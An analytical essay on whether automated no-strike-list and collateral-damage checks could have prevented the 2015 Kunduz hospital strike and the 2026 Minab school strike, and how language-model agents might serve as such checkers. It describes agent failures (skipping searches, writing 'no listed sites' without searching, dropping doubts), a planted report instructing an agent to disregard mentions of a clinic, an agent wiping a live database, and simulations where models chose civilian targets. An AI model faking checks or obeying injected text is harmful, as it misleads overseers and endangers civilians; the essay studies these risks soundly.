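In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that was on a no-strike list the crew didn't have. In February 2026 US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, that US intelligence still listed as a naval facility. A program that compared every target with the no-strike list would probably have stopped the attack on the hospital. It would probably have approved the strike on the school every time it ran, because the intelligence record was wrong.

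### Kunduz: a listed hospital

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran the hospital and had given US forces its coordinates, most recently a few days before the attack. Most of the public information about the American side comes from the US military's own investigation. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, summarised it for reporters in November 2015, and US Central Command released a redacted version in April 2016.

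Afghan special forces wanted air support while they cleared a former national intelligence service building that they believed insurgents were using. An AC-130, a converted cargo plane that circles a target and fires cannons from its side, took off 69 minutes early to support them because of a report that troops were in a fight. The crew left without the usual briefing or the charts that marked no-strike sites. Headquarters might still have sent the information, but the aircraft's electronic systems failed in flight, and the crew could no longer transmit video or exchange electronic messages. That left the hospital's no-strike entry available at Bagram Airfield but not on the aircraft.

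Positive identification (PID) failed next. The crew thought someone had fired a missile at them and moved to a more distant orbit, where their targeting systems were less accurate. When they entered the coordinates of the intelligence building, the sensors pointed at an open field more than 300 metres away from it. They looked nearby for a large building that fitted the description they had heard, and chose the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates pointed the sensors at the correct building. The crew noticed the mismatch but trusted the description over the coordinates.

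Headquarters at Bagram had one more chance to catch the mistake. About a minute before firing, the crew radioed in the coordinates of the building they were going to attack, which were the hospital's. Staff at headquarters had the no-strike list and knew where the hospital was, but nobody noticed that the coordinates matched. According to the investigation, the broken data link added to the confusion, and staff believed that troops on the ground needed help immediately.

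The aircraft opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF phoned a US officer at Bagram at 2:20, but headquarters didn't understand what was happening until 2:37, after the firing had ended. The crew had fired 211 shells, and MSF counted 42 dead. Central Command disciplined 16 people and decided that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

MSF disputes some of this, in particular the finding that the crew could see no sign of a hospital at night. Its own review describes the hospital as one of the few brightly lit buildings in the city. The lighting matters a great deal for judging the crew, but it would not affect an automated check, which compares coordinates.

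### What a check at Kunduz would have needed

Whether an automated check would have caught the hospital in Kunduz depends on which coordinates the program received. The planned target was the intelligence building, several hundred metres from the hospital. A search within 200 metres (an invented figure) of that building would have missed the hospital. A search within 500 metres would have found it, but staff could reasonably have noted it as a neighbour and carried on. Either result would have been correct for the planned target but would not have helped, because the crew were no longer following the plan.

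Checking the coordinates the crew read out would have flagged the hospital if its entry on the no-strike list had included an outline or a generous buffer around its centre point. A minute is long enough to type in a grid reference and get an answer. Because the data link was down, someone at Bagram would have had to enter the numbers by hand and radio the crew to hold fire.

The aircraft could also have carried the list, with a program checking it against wherever the guns were pointing. This check wouldn't depend on the link, but the crew would have to load the list before take-off, and this crew left without their charts. Engineers could lock the guns until a current list is loaded, but crews going to help soldiers under fire would have good reason to object to the lock, and commanders would soon want an override.

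Staff might have overridden a match, because they thought they were protecting troops and the rules allow an urgent attack on a listed site when troops are taking fire from it. But the crew had seen no hostile activity at the building. A match would have given headquarters a specific reason to ask why a gunship supporting a raid on an intelligence building was aiming at a hospital, and it is hard to think of an answer that would have let the attack go ahead. Even if staff had run the search only when the first shells landed, stopping the crew three minutes later would have prevented most of the 29-minute attack.

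None of this involves artificial intelligence. Of the two checks, only the list check was likely to help, because the edition of the Joint Chiefs' instruction published that December doesn't require a formal collateral damage estimate for aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres.

### Minab: the strike and its toll

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite branch of Iran's armed forces. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles struck the school during lessons. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

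Accounts differ on the number and timing of the strikes. In Bloomberg's account, carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds. Just Security describes three missiles in rapid succession, the second hitting a prayer room where the principal had reportedly gathered the children after the first. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* puts two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. If the gap was that long, someone might have had time to see what the first missile had done and cancel the next, but rerunning the list check in between would have given the same answer as before.

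The death toll isn't settled either. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026). Human Rights Watch researchers matched some of the names on published lists with details on body bags and caskets. In March, the US broadcaster NPR reported at least 165 civilian deaths (Michigan Public, 2026). Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Amnesty International's count of 156, including 120 children. In June, Bloomberg put the toll at nearly 200, and in September at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

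These counts disagree about who died as well as how many. Amnesty's figures imply that 36 adults died, and state media's imply 14. Even the lowest total is far higher than the death toll at Kunduz.

### What is established

Satellite images showed that the building was a school. In 2013 it was inside the same compound as the base, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, the Los Angeles Times reports. In December 2025, less than three months before the strike, images showed dozens of people playing in the yard, according to LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν*, a Greek outlet's account of reporting by CNN.

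The evidence that the missiles were American is also strong. The investigative group Bellingcat found a video of a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base the same day, and munitions experts judged fragments to be consistent with a Tomahawk. Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, which had carried out the strike. The general submitted findings in April. A US official told CNN's Zachary Cohen (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*) that the delay since then came from the need to examine failures going back years. Cohen's other sources said commanders had also not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts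 review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The US official said the investigation replaced that stage.

President Trump said in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but he doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. In October Pentagon officials were planning to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the Pentagon said at the time that the investigation was continuing and that it had no updates. Almost everything known about the cause therefore comes from anonymous sources.

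### What unnamed sources say about the data

CNN reported in March, citing two sources briefed on the preliminary findings, that Central Command had worked out the target's coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (reprinted by KSL as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). Just Security adds that the agency's target coding still labelled the building as part of the base.

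In June Bloomberg explained how a correction failed to reach the official targeting database. In 2019 an analyst reviewing possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and wrote a note in a digital tool that was not linked to the database. According to the article, which the Los Angeles Times carried, staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the record.

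CNN's report of 7 July is more damaging because it concerns commanders' decisions rather than how the systems were connected. Three sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was years out of date and needed rechecking. Two said the commanders did this for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. According to Harici, a Turkish outlet, the warnings were part of the target development system, in which a senior officer had to approve each addition to the strike list. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had tried to update the old records, but started with mobile and higher-threat targets and left fixed sites largely unverified.

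Dozens of outlets repeated this story, but the ones that name a source cite CNN, so they don't independently confirm it. But the claim is fairly specific and fits Bloomberg's separate reporting on the age of the data. It doesn't establish whether an officer saw and dismissed a warning on the school's own record, or whether commanders approved a whole batch of old records at once without checking each one.

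The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that the New York Times found targeting staff had used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is odd, because an image from around 2019 ought to show the painted walls and pitch that were visible in 2018. The image may have been older than reported or too coarse, or the school may have been visible in it but nobody recognised it. In any case, seven years is far outside the 90-day limit in the 2015 edition of the instruction.

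### Did AI play a part?

The debate about AI has suffered from treating several different claims as one.

The weakest claim is that a machine mistook a school for a naval building. The military label dated from when the building was part of the base, and people had left it in place for years. Just Security reports that investigators were considering whether the error began with an AI-assisted mapping system, but that officials thought this unlikely.

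More plausibly, software moved the school up the list of targets. Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. People involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and that it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets that day. Nothing public shows whether Claude handled the school's record, or whether Maven ranked the site using a language model, a fixed formula or a search set up by a person. A simple program that sorted naval targets by importance could have recommended the same building.

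The best-supported claim, which officials involved in the investigation made to Bloomberg, is that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why staff expected this. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was to blame.

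Palantir's account of the software and the officials' account of the staff could both be right. If a program does exactly what its contract requires but its users believe it does more, a check is lost without anyone deciding to remove it. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that users of tools like Maven often come to believe the tools do more than they do.

Bloomberg's account is hard to reconcile with CNN's on one point. If the system warned people about old data, why were staff waiting for Maven to warn them? A warning in the targeting database may not have been carried over with the record into Maven, so that senior officers saw it and the staff working downstream did not. The two groups of sources may instead be describing different people. Only the investigation report could settle this, and the answer would greatly affect what needs fixing.

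### What a check at Minab would have needed

Since the database classed the school as a naval facility, a standard list check would presumably have returned no match. The check could have succeeded only if someone had created a separate protected record for the school, which is possible for a site inside or beside a base. The Joint Chiefs' guidance gives the example of a clinic on an army base. An area search would then have found the school's record at a distance of zero. Public accounts don't establish whether such a record existed, but the reports of a single uncorrected classification make it unlikely.

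The damage estimate would have been little help. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the school was the direct target of a precision strike, not collateral damage from an attack on the base. If analysts believed the whole building was naval rather than dual-use, they could have recorded zero civilians in it while the classrooms were full.

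Catching the error would have required a check of the record itself, using information from outside the list.

| Possible check | Data or connection it needs | Likely result for the school |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the target with the NSL | An entry for the school | No match |
| Test the age of the record | The date of the last real review | A warning, which CNN's sources say existed |
| Look for analysts' remarks on the same site | A link to the tool with the 2019 remark | A note about changes at the site |
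| Search public maps and websites | Current open data, matched by location | A school at the target's coordinates |
| Compare old and new images | A recent image of the site | New walls, a separate entrance and a playground |

Connecting the analyst's tool to the database might not have been enough. Bloomberg describes remarks about changes to the site. If the analyst wrote about new walls and never used the word "school", a program searching for that word would have missed the note. A safer rule would be to hold any target until someone had resolved all remarks about it. Even then, a reviewer might have left the building's label unchanged, as those who reviewed it after 2019 did.

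A check against public data would have been more direct. The school had been online for years and appeared in open mapping data, according to Just Security. A program could have searched that data in seconds and found a school exactly where the missile was going to land. Public maps contain many mistakes, and an enemy could add false schools to them, so a match shouldn't automatically protect a building. But it should prompt a person to look at a new photograph, which in this case would have shown a playground.

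If CNN's sources are right, an automated age test gave the correct warning but changed nothing, because a senior officer could approve the target anyway. A program that blocked the target's release until someone had examined a recent image would have been much more likely to catch the error.

The United States chose when to start this war, and most of the delay from rechecking targets would have come before it began, though commanders would object that there was no time. If a fresh look took an analyst 15 minutes (an invented figure), checking the 1,000 or so targets of the first day would take 250 hours, or ten hours for a team of 25. Harder cases would take longer, and some images would be missing. Analysts had a sensible reason for updating mobile targets first, since a launcher can be somewhere else by evening. But the people inside a building also change, and after ten years a record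 of a building may be no more reliable than an old sighting of a mobile target.

Lawyers have reached a similar view of what was feasible. According to Just Security, using such old data for a fixed site visible in unclassified images is difficult to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Just Security doubts that the strike was a war crime, because that would require intent, and considers dereliction of duty under US military law the more realistic charge. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission went further in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and that the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence". Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*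 reports that the White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having "accomplished nothing for human rights".

If CNN's account of the warnings is accurate, it weakens, but doesn't refute, the part of Just Security's argument that assumes nobody had specifically warned commanders about the misclassification. A warning that a record is old is different from a warning that the building is a school, and an officer who ignores many identical warnings about old records may have learned nothing about any particular building.

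A human reviewer might have done better, but Central Command's civilian harm team, by then reduced to one person, did not review the site. Officials told Bloomberg it was unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

### When the record is both

Minab involved both a wrong record and undelivered information. The targeting database held the wrong record, and a remark that could have corrected it was in another tool and never reached the database. A list check would not have found that remark because it doesn't cover that tool. At Kunduz, the undelivered information was on the no-strike list itself, so a search of the list was enough to find it.

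The 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people, involved a different error. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that US databases still placed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. The embassy was a known protected site and its function was correctly recorded, but a search at the new address would have returned nothing. Copying the record to more aircraft would not have helped. Someone had to notice that the embassy had moved, and Tenet acknowledged that American officials had visited the new building.

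## Language-model agents as checkers: proposals, mechanism and tests

At both Minab and Belgrade, someone on the American side had information that could have corrected the record. A search of the no-strike list doesn't cover analysts' notes or people's memories of a visit. The best argument for giving language models part of the two checks is that they can read notes, emails and reports in many languages. Public accounts don't establish whether any US command has given them this role.

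### What is public

The Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that Central Command used in the war with Iran, has a function for collateral damage estimates. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists it alongside object recognition, planning and post-strike assessment, and says that many of Maven's tools use AI. It doesn't specify which ones, so the estimates may just come from an accredited program with a new interface.

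The reports about Claude, Anthropic's language model, concern an earlier stage of targeting. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites several people familiar with US operations who said that tools such as Claude sifted data to flag possible targets for commanders. RUSI also mentions Claude's reported use in Maven, but doesn't connect it to the damage estimates. Claude may not stay in Maven. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on military use, and Hudson, a commentator for Foreign Policy in Focus, cites a Reuters report that Palantir would have to remove Anthropic's technology from the system.

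On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced a set of AI agents for targeting and battle management. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and Lumbra are building them in partnership with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the first uses will include "predictive targeting". The Department of War promises to test the agents rigorously and reduce "collateral risk", but its announcement does not mention no-strike lists or damage estimates.

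The department also promises that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That rules out an agent that gives the order to fire, but an agent could still decide which nearby sites to report to the commander.

The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it. According to Bloomberg, which reviewed the document, it describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In a no-strike list check today, an analyst starts the search, reads the result and passes the target on. In the future systems, an agent could do all three unless the person monitoring it stepped in.

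The doctrine suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on the history of automated targeting cautions that automation doesn't replace human thinking. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That assurance covers a list check only if the Pentagon counts it as one of those decisions rather than as paperwork that comes before them.

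Lyngaas explains that the law makes commanders responsible for their decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI. A command could therefore hand the checks to an agent, as long as the commander still took all feasible precautions.

None of these accounts describes a language-model agent running either check. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check comes closest, because it can use signs of civilians that AI tools have found and a person has confirmed. Palantir engineer Esteban Burgos-Herrera told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the tools can pick up "transient civilian presences" that users might otherwise struggle to capture. In that design, the AI supplies evidence and a fixed search performs the check. An agent would also choose which searches to run and interpret the results.

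### How an agent would handle the warehouse

A language model produces only text. To use a tool, it writes a request in a set format, giving the tool's name and the values to enter. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another request or its answer.

Two of the worst failures follow from this arrangement. If the model never writes the request, no search happens. Because the model writes whatever plausibly comes next, it can also produce the sentence "No listed sites within 110 metres" even if no search has happened.

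Suppose it is Monday evening, and planners want to strike the warehouse on Tuesday morning. The clinic to the north is too new to be on the no-strike list, but an aid group has mentioned it in a report. An agent has to carry out both checks and write a page for the approving officer. (All the details are invented, as before.)

| Step | What a fixed program does better | What a language model adds |
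|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the records | Finds every record with a given number, code or location | Finds reports that describe the place in unexpected words |
| Run the list search and the estimate | Does all the geometry and arithmetic | Can notice an odd value before entering it |
| Read the reports | Extracts dates and coordinates in a standard format | Reads free text, poor scans and foreign languages |
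| Reconcile conflicts | Applies a set rule, such as keeping the stricter entry | Works out how two reports could both be true |
| Write the summary | Copies results exactly | Explains the reasons and the doubts |
| Escalate | Stops the target whenever a set condition applies | Recognises a problem that no rule covers |

The agent first collects the warehouse's database record and searches for reports about the area. Suppose there are 400 reports, and the search tool returns the 20 that best match the word "warehouse" and the name of the town. The aid group wrote about "the new health post behind the mill", so its report ranks 60th and the agent doesn't receive it. Nothing in the results shows that a report is missing. A good agent would search again for medical sites, trying words such as "health post" and "dispensary". A search by function code can't vary its wording in this way.

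But an agent can retrieve only what its tools can reach. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published case studies in 2026 on using AI for ammunition supply and for planning daily air sorties. It found that the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which existed only at individual units, in slides or in spreadsheets they had designed themselves. Neither case involved a no-strike list, but the analyst's note about the Minab school was also in a tool with no link to the database.

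Next, the agent should send the warehouse's outline and a radius to the list-matching program, and the details of the nearby buildings to the estimating program. It might skip a call. If it has just checked three neighbouring targets and all three came back clear, it could report a fourth clear result without running the check, because that is a very likely continuation of the text. Engineers can prevent this by having the surrounding software run the search every time and attach the original output to the file.

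A wrong value is harder to catch. Suppose the planners postpone the strike to 10 p.m. and the agent still enters "day". The estimating program returns 3 expected casualties for the houses, which is the correct daytime figure, but the night-time figure is 7. The log would show a call to the right tool and its answer, so a reviewer who only looked for skipped calls would find nothing wrong.

A language model could help most by reading the reports. The aid group mentions that the clinic vaccinates children on Tuesdays. If the agent finds that sentence, the planners learn that families queue in the yard, and the estimate for Tuesday morning rises from 3 to 48.

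A mistranslation could undo this. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the Associated Press had found that Israeli forces were using language models to translate intercepted Arabic, and that a model had mistaken a reference to a "payment" for one to a "payload". Someone caught that error, but a checker could make one that hides civilians. The Arabic words for a clinic (*mustawsaf*) and a warehouse (*mustawda*) begin with the same four letters, so a model reading a blurred scan could mistake the clinic for a second warehouse.

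Reports can also contain text that someone wrote to mislead the agent. A language model receives its instructions and its documents as the same kind of input, so it may follow an instruction in a document as if its operator had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, a planted report could include an instruction to disregard all earlier mentions of a clinic, which a human reader would find very strange but the agent might follow.

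The agent then has to reconcile conflicting reports. Suppose the new clinic is called Al-Noor, and a patrol reported last week that "the Al-Noor clinic has closed", meaning an older clinic of the same name on the other side of town. An agent that confuses the two could write that the clinic opened last month and closed last week, which sounds reasonable and accounts for both reports. A matching program would have shown two places three kilometres apart. The agent could do better than the program by noticing the distance and explaining that there are two clinics, but its wrong explanation would sound as plausible as its correct one.

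An agent can easily leave doubts out of its summary. Suppose the aid group's report ends, "We believe the clinic still opens on Tuesdays, but we have not been there since the road closed." One agent might shorten this to "clinic status unconfirmed". A second agent, turning those notes into a page for the officer, might drop the clinic and write "No listed protected site within 110 metres". That sentence is true because the clinic isn't on the list, but an officer who reads only that page has no reason to open the report.

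Finally, the agent should refer the case to a person, because it has found a possible clinic that isn't on the list. If it is told to escalate whenever it is unsure, this safeguard depends on it recognising its own uncertainty, and an agent that has confused the two clinics may show none. A fixed rule, such as stopping every target with a medical site mentioned nearby, works better here, but it still depends on the agent finding the mention and locating the site correctly. An agent could also escalate nearly everything, in which case staff would have to read as much as before, plus the agent's summary.

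### How reliably agents use their tools

Much of the public argument about military agents relies on general claims about the technology. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argued in July 2025 that some tasks are beyond what language models can compute. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) explains his reasoning. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and performs a limited number of operations for each one. If a task needs more, the model can still produce an answer, but there is no reason to expect it to be right. Sikka therefore urges "extreme care" wherever accuracy matters.

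Sikka's argument applies only partly to these checks, because an agent can pass the steps that need exact computation, the list search and the estimate, to a program that does them properly. The limit matters again if the agent skips the program and writes its own answer. His argument is a good reason to keep the arithmetic out of the model, but we can learn very little from it about how often a model will misread a patrol report.

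Illia Pashkov, who founded SINT Labs and edits a publication about agents, is more enthusiastic. He told Defense One that he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also described a company whose agent wiped a live database, and warned that the danger is a confident agent "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". Khlaaf put the basic accuracy of military AI systems at 30% to 60%, but she cited no study in the interview and didn't tie the figure to a task. Her range therefore can't be used as an error rate for list checks, and Pashkov's account of the time saved isn't evidence that the work was correct.

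An overseer needs a failure rate for each step, because even a low rate causes many failures when there are many targets. Lyngaas reports that retired General Erik Kurilla, who used to lead Central Command, said the command built a system able to strike more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. If an agent skipped the list search in 0.5% of cases, then at 1,000 targets a day, about five would go forward each day without a search. A demonstration on 20 targets would show no skipped search about 90% of the time (0.995 to the 20th power), so a buyer could watch several successful demonstrations without seeing the problem.

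A failure rate also applies only to the agent that was tested. If two units give the same model different instructions and documents, one unit's agent may find the aid group's report every time while the other's may never look for it. Many offices in the department are starting to deploy agents. A defence intelligence security official told Defense One that people have many opportunities to build their own, but said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge.

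According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and parts of the intelligence community all use Maven. A tested agent inside such a shared platform could bring every unit that uses it up to the same standard, but a fault in the agent would affect all of them at once.

### A checker that repeats the mistake

If one agent proposes targets and another checks them, the second adds less protection when it fails in the same cases as the first.

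Suppose the first agent proposes 1,000 targets, and 20 of them are protected sites that it has misread as military. The checking agent misreads 10% of protected sites overall. If its errors are independent of the first agent's, it misses 2 of the 20 on average. But if both agents run on the same model, the checker will tend to misread the same blurred scans and ambiguous words. If it repeats the first agent's mistake at 14 of the 20 sites and misreads 10% of the other six, it misses 14.6 on average, about seven times as many.

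The checker could still score 90% in a test on protected sites chosen at random, because most of those would be easy for both agents. Testers have to measure it on the cases the first agent gets wrong to find out how much it adds.

Using another company's model for the check would probably help with misreadings, though not completely, since companies train their models on much of the same public text. It wouldn't help with errors in data that both models use. Two models that looked up the Minab school in the targeting database would both have found it listed as a naval facility.

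The new doctrine seems too optimistic about corroboration. Bloomberg quotes a passage saying that AI may quickly compare target data from several platforms to corroborate it. Corroboration requires sources that could have disagreed. If three platforms have all copied a building's label from MIDB, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the original entry, but an agent could easily write that "three sources confirm" the label. A better comparison, which several targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg, is an automated check against public sites such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to review. The people who put a school on a public map didn't get their information from a US military database, so they are unlikely to have made the same mistake. A fixed program can do this check without a language model.

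The first agent's reasoning can also influence the second. Suppose the proposal describes men carrying crates into a "weapons store", and an aid group's report mentions weekly deliveries to the same building. A checker that has read the proposal may count the deliveries as further evidence of weapons, while one given only the coordinates might reasonably treat them as possible deliveries of medicine. The same thing happens to people, but the problem is easier to fix with software because an operator can start a new checker without showing it the proposal.

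### What models did when they chose the targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how often language models choose civilian targets in a simulated conflict. Drinkall, of the Oxford Internet Institute, used three general-purpose models: Meta's Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5. In each simulation, six agents running on the same model played the leaders of fictional countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Each turn, every agent read a summary of events, wrote out its reasoning and chose three actions from a menu of 30.

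The menu included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five were on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each model, set in the South China Sea, eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Result | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
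|---|---|---|---|
| Average civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Average dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Drinkall calls the first and third rows the civilian target rate and the dual-use target rate, but they are counts, not percentages. In each simulation, six agents choose three actions on each of 14 turns, which makes 252 choices. Civilian strikes were therefore about 1.4% of Llama's choices and about 0.4% of Gemini's. That is still a lot of attacks on hospitals and refugee camps for a system that a military might use to suggest options.

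With only 30 simulations per model, the averages are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's average number of civilian strikes runs from 2.03 to 4.91, and for Gemini's from 0.11 to 1.69. The difference between the two is statistically significant, but GPT-4o can't be reliably distinguished from either. The models' dual-use counts didn't differ significantly, and strikes on dual-use targets may be lawful anyway.

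Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty figure based on the average death toll in three real attacks, such as 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The average figure for the strikes the three models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These figures are useful for comparing models, but they are much cruder than a collateral damage estimate because they don't account for the time of day, any warnings or how many people were there.

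Half of the available actions were strikes, and Drinkall accepts that this could have made the models more aggressive. There was no human comparison group, so nobody knows how often officers or students would have chosen the refugee camp in the same game. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones, or versions adapted for military use, could behave quite differently.

The larger problem for assessing checkers is that the menu labelled every target, so a model that chose "civilian hospital" had been told what it was attacking. A checker's main job is to notice things, such as that a building is a hospital when the database calls it something else. Drinkall measured what the models were willing to do. A model that never attacks a hospital in the game could still overlook the clinic beside the warehouse, and one that attacks several might be very good at finding clinics in aid reports.

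Mavi and colleagues (2025), whose work Drinkall discusses, instead tested whether models would refuse unlawful targeting orders. Such refusals would matter if an officer told an agent to approve a strike on a known hospital. But at Kunduz and Minab, the people involved believed they were attacking a military target, so an agent would have had no such order to refuse.

In Drinkall's simulations, the models chose more harmful targets as the simulations went on, and Drinkall cites other researchers who found that small early errors can grow over a long exchange. An agent that checks many targets in a single session could have a similar problem, for instance by carrying a wrong assumption about a district from the third target to the thirtieth. Starting a new session for each target would be an easy precaution.

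### A rule-based assessment of attacks on AI systems

*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) proposes a model for estimating the harm to civilians when a force attacks an enemy's AI system, for example by planting malware in a system that shares computers with a hospital. The AI system in the title is the target. The US instruction had no joint method for cyber operations in 2015, so the model addresses a real gap, but it wouldn't estimate the harm from bombing the warehouse.

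It doesn't use a language model either. Maathuis and Cools built an ontology, a structured vocabulary that defines things such as targets, attacks and effects and the relations between them, so that software can apply logical rules. They give two rules as examples:

- If the quality of the target system's data scores 0.5 or less and the attack would cause collateral damage, the software marks the decision as carrying a collateral risk.
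- If the probability of collateral damage is at least 0.75 and the expected severity is "Severe", the software calls for a way to reduce the harm.

The model was tried on one invented case, in which a state plans a cyberattack on an enemy decision-support system that shares infrastructure with civilian emergency services. The data quality is 0.45, the probability of harm is 0.81 and the severity is "Severe", so both rules apply. The suggested remedy is to delay the attack until the civilian systems can be separated.

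Since Maathuis and Cools invented both the case and the rules, the example shows only that the software applies the rules as written. They didn't compare the software's results with a real attack or with the judgement of experienced planners. They also didn't test whether 0.75 is the right threshold. At a probability of 0.74, the second rule would not have applied, though the danger to the emergency services would have been practically the same.

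Their first rule treats poor data as a reason for concern, and that idea would still suit the list check. When the data is poor, an ordinary list search often finds no protected sites and raises no warning. A program that followed their approach would raise one if the only record of a neighbourhood was ten years old, even if it found no protected sites there.

Maathuis and Cools also point out that a user can trace which values triggered their second rule. An agent's explanation can't offer the same assurance, because a language model generates it in the same way as its answer. If the agent writes that it cleared the warehouse "after checking all the available reports", the user has to check the log of its tool calls to find out whether it opened them.

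## What a casualty threshold can and cannot decide

Someone has to choose the number at which a casualty rule triggers. For US strikes, that number was the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), and a strike expected to cause more civilian casualties than the NCV needed higher approval. A program can compare an estimate with an NCV faster and more consistently than any officer, but this settles much less than it seems to, because the comparison only determines whether the strike needs higher approval.

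In the 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff leave the number to the Secretary of Defense or the President, who set it in the rules of engagement or other guidance for each operation. If neither does, the combatant commander may set one. The number has varied over time and by target. According to Defense Daily, US forces had an NCV of 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while for much of the Obama administration the NCV for most targets was zero. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the war against ISIS, said that Osama bin Laden would have had an NCV of 30, while a low-level commander's was typically zero.

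A casualty estimate must exceed the NCV to trigger referral to the Secretary of Defense or the President. With an NCV of 5, an estimate of 5 is rated low and an estimate of 6 is rated high. A strike rated low before level 5 of the collateral damage estimation process is never compared with the NCV.

The NCV therefore determines who approves a strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the method as a way to apply policy limits that go beyond the law, such as those reflecting a foreign partner's sensitivities. They also write that nothing in the method "limits or increases" a commander's rights and obligations under the law of war. Comparing a strike's casualty estimate with the NCV does not establish whether the strike is lawful or a crime.

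### Two strikes with the same estimate

In one hypothetical case, fighters are loading the rockets from the warehouse onto launchers, and staff have good evidence that the fighters will launch them within the hour at a barracks where 200 soldiers are asleep. In another, a similar warehouse holds spare uniforms for the same group, which has plenty more elsewhere. Staff expect a strike in either case to kill three civilians and can find no feasible way to reduce that number.

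| | Rockets | Uniforms |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian deaths | 3 | 3 |
| Result with an NCV of 5 | Low | Low |
| Result with an NCV of 2 | High, needs higher approval | High, needs higher approval |
| What the strike gains | Protects 200 soldiers from imminent attack | Inconveniences the group for a few days |
| Is the harm excessive? | Probably not | Almost certainly |

Any NCV gives the same result for both strikes, because it is compared only with their expected harm. The law also requires weighing that harm against what each attack would gain.

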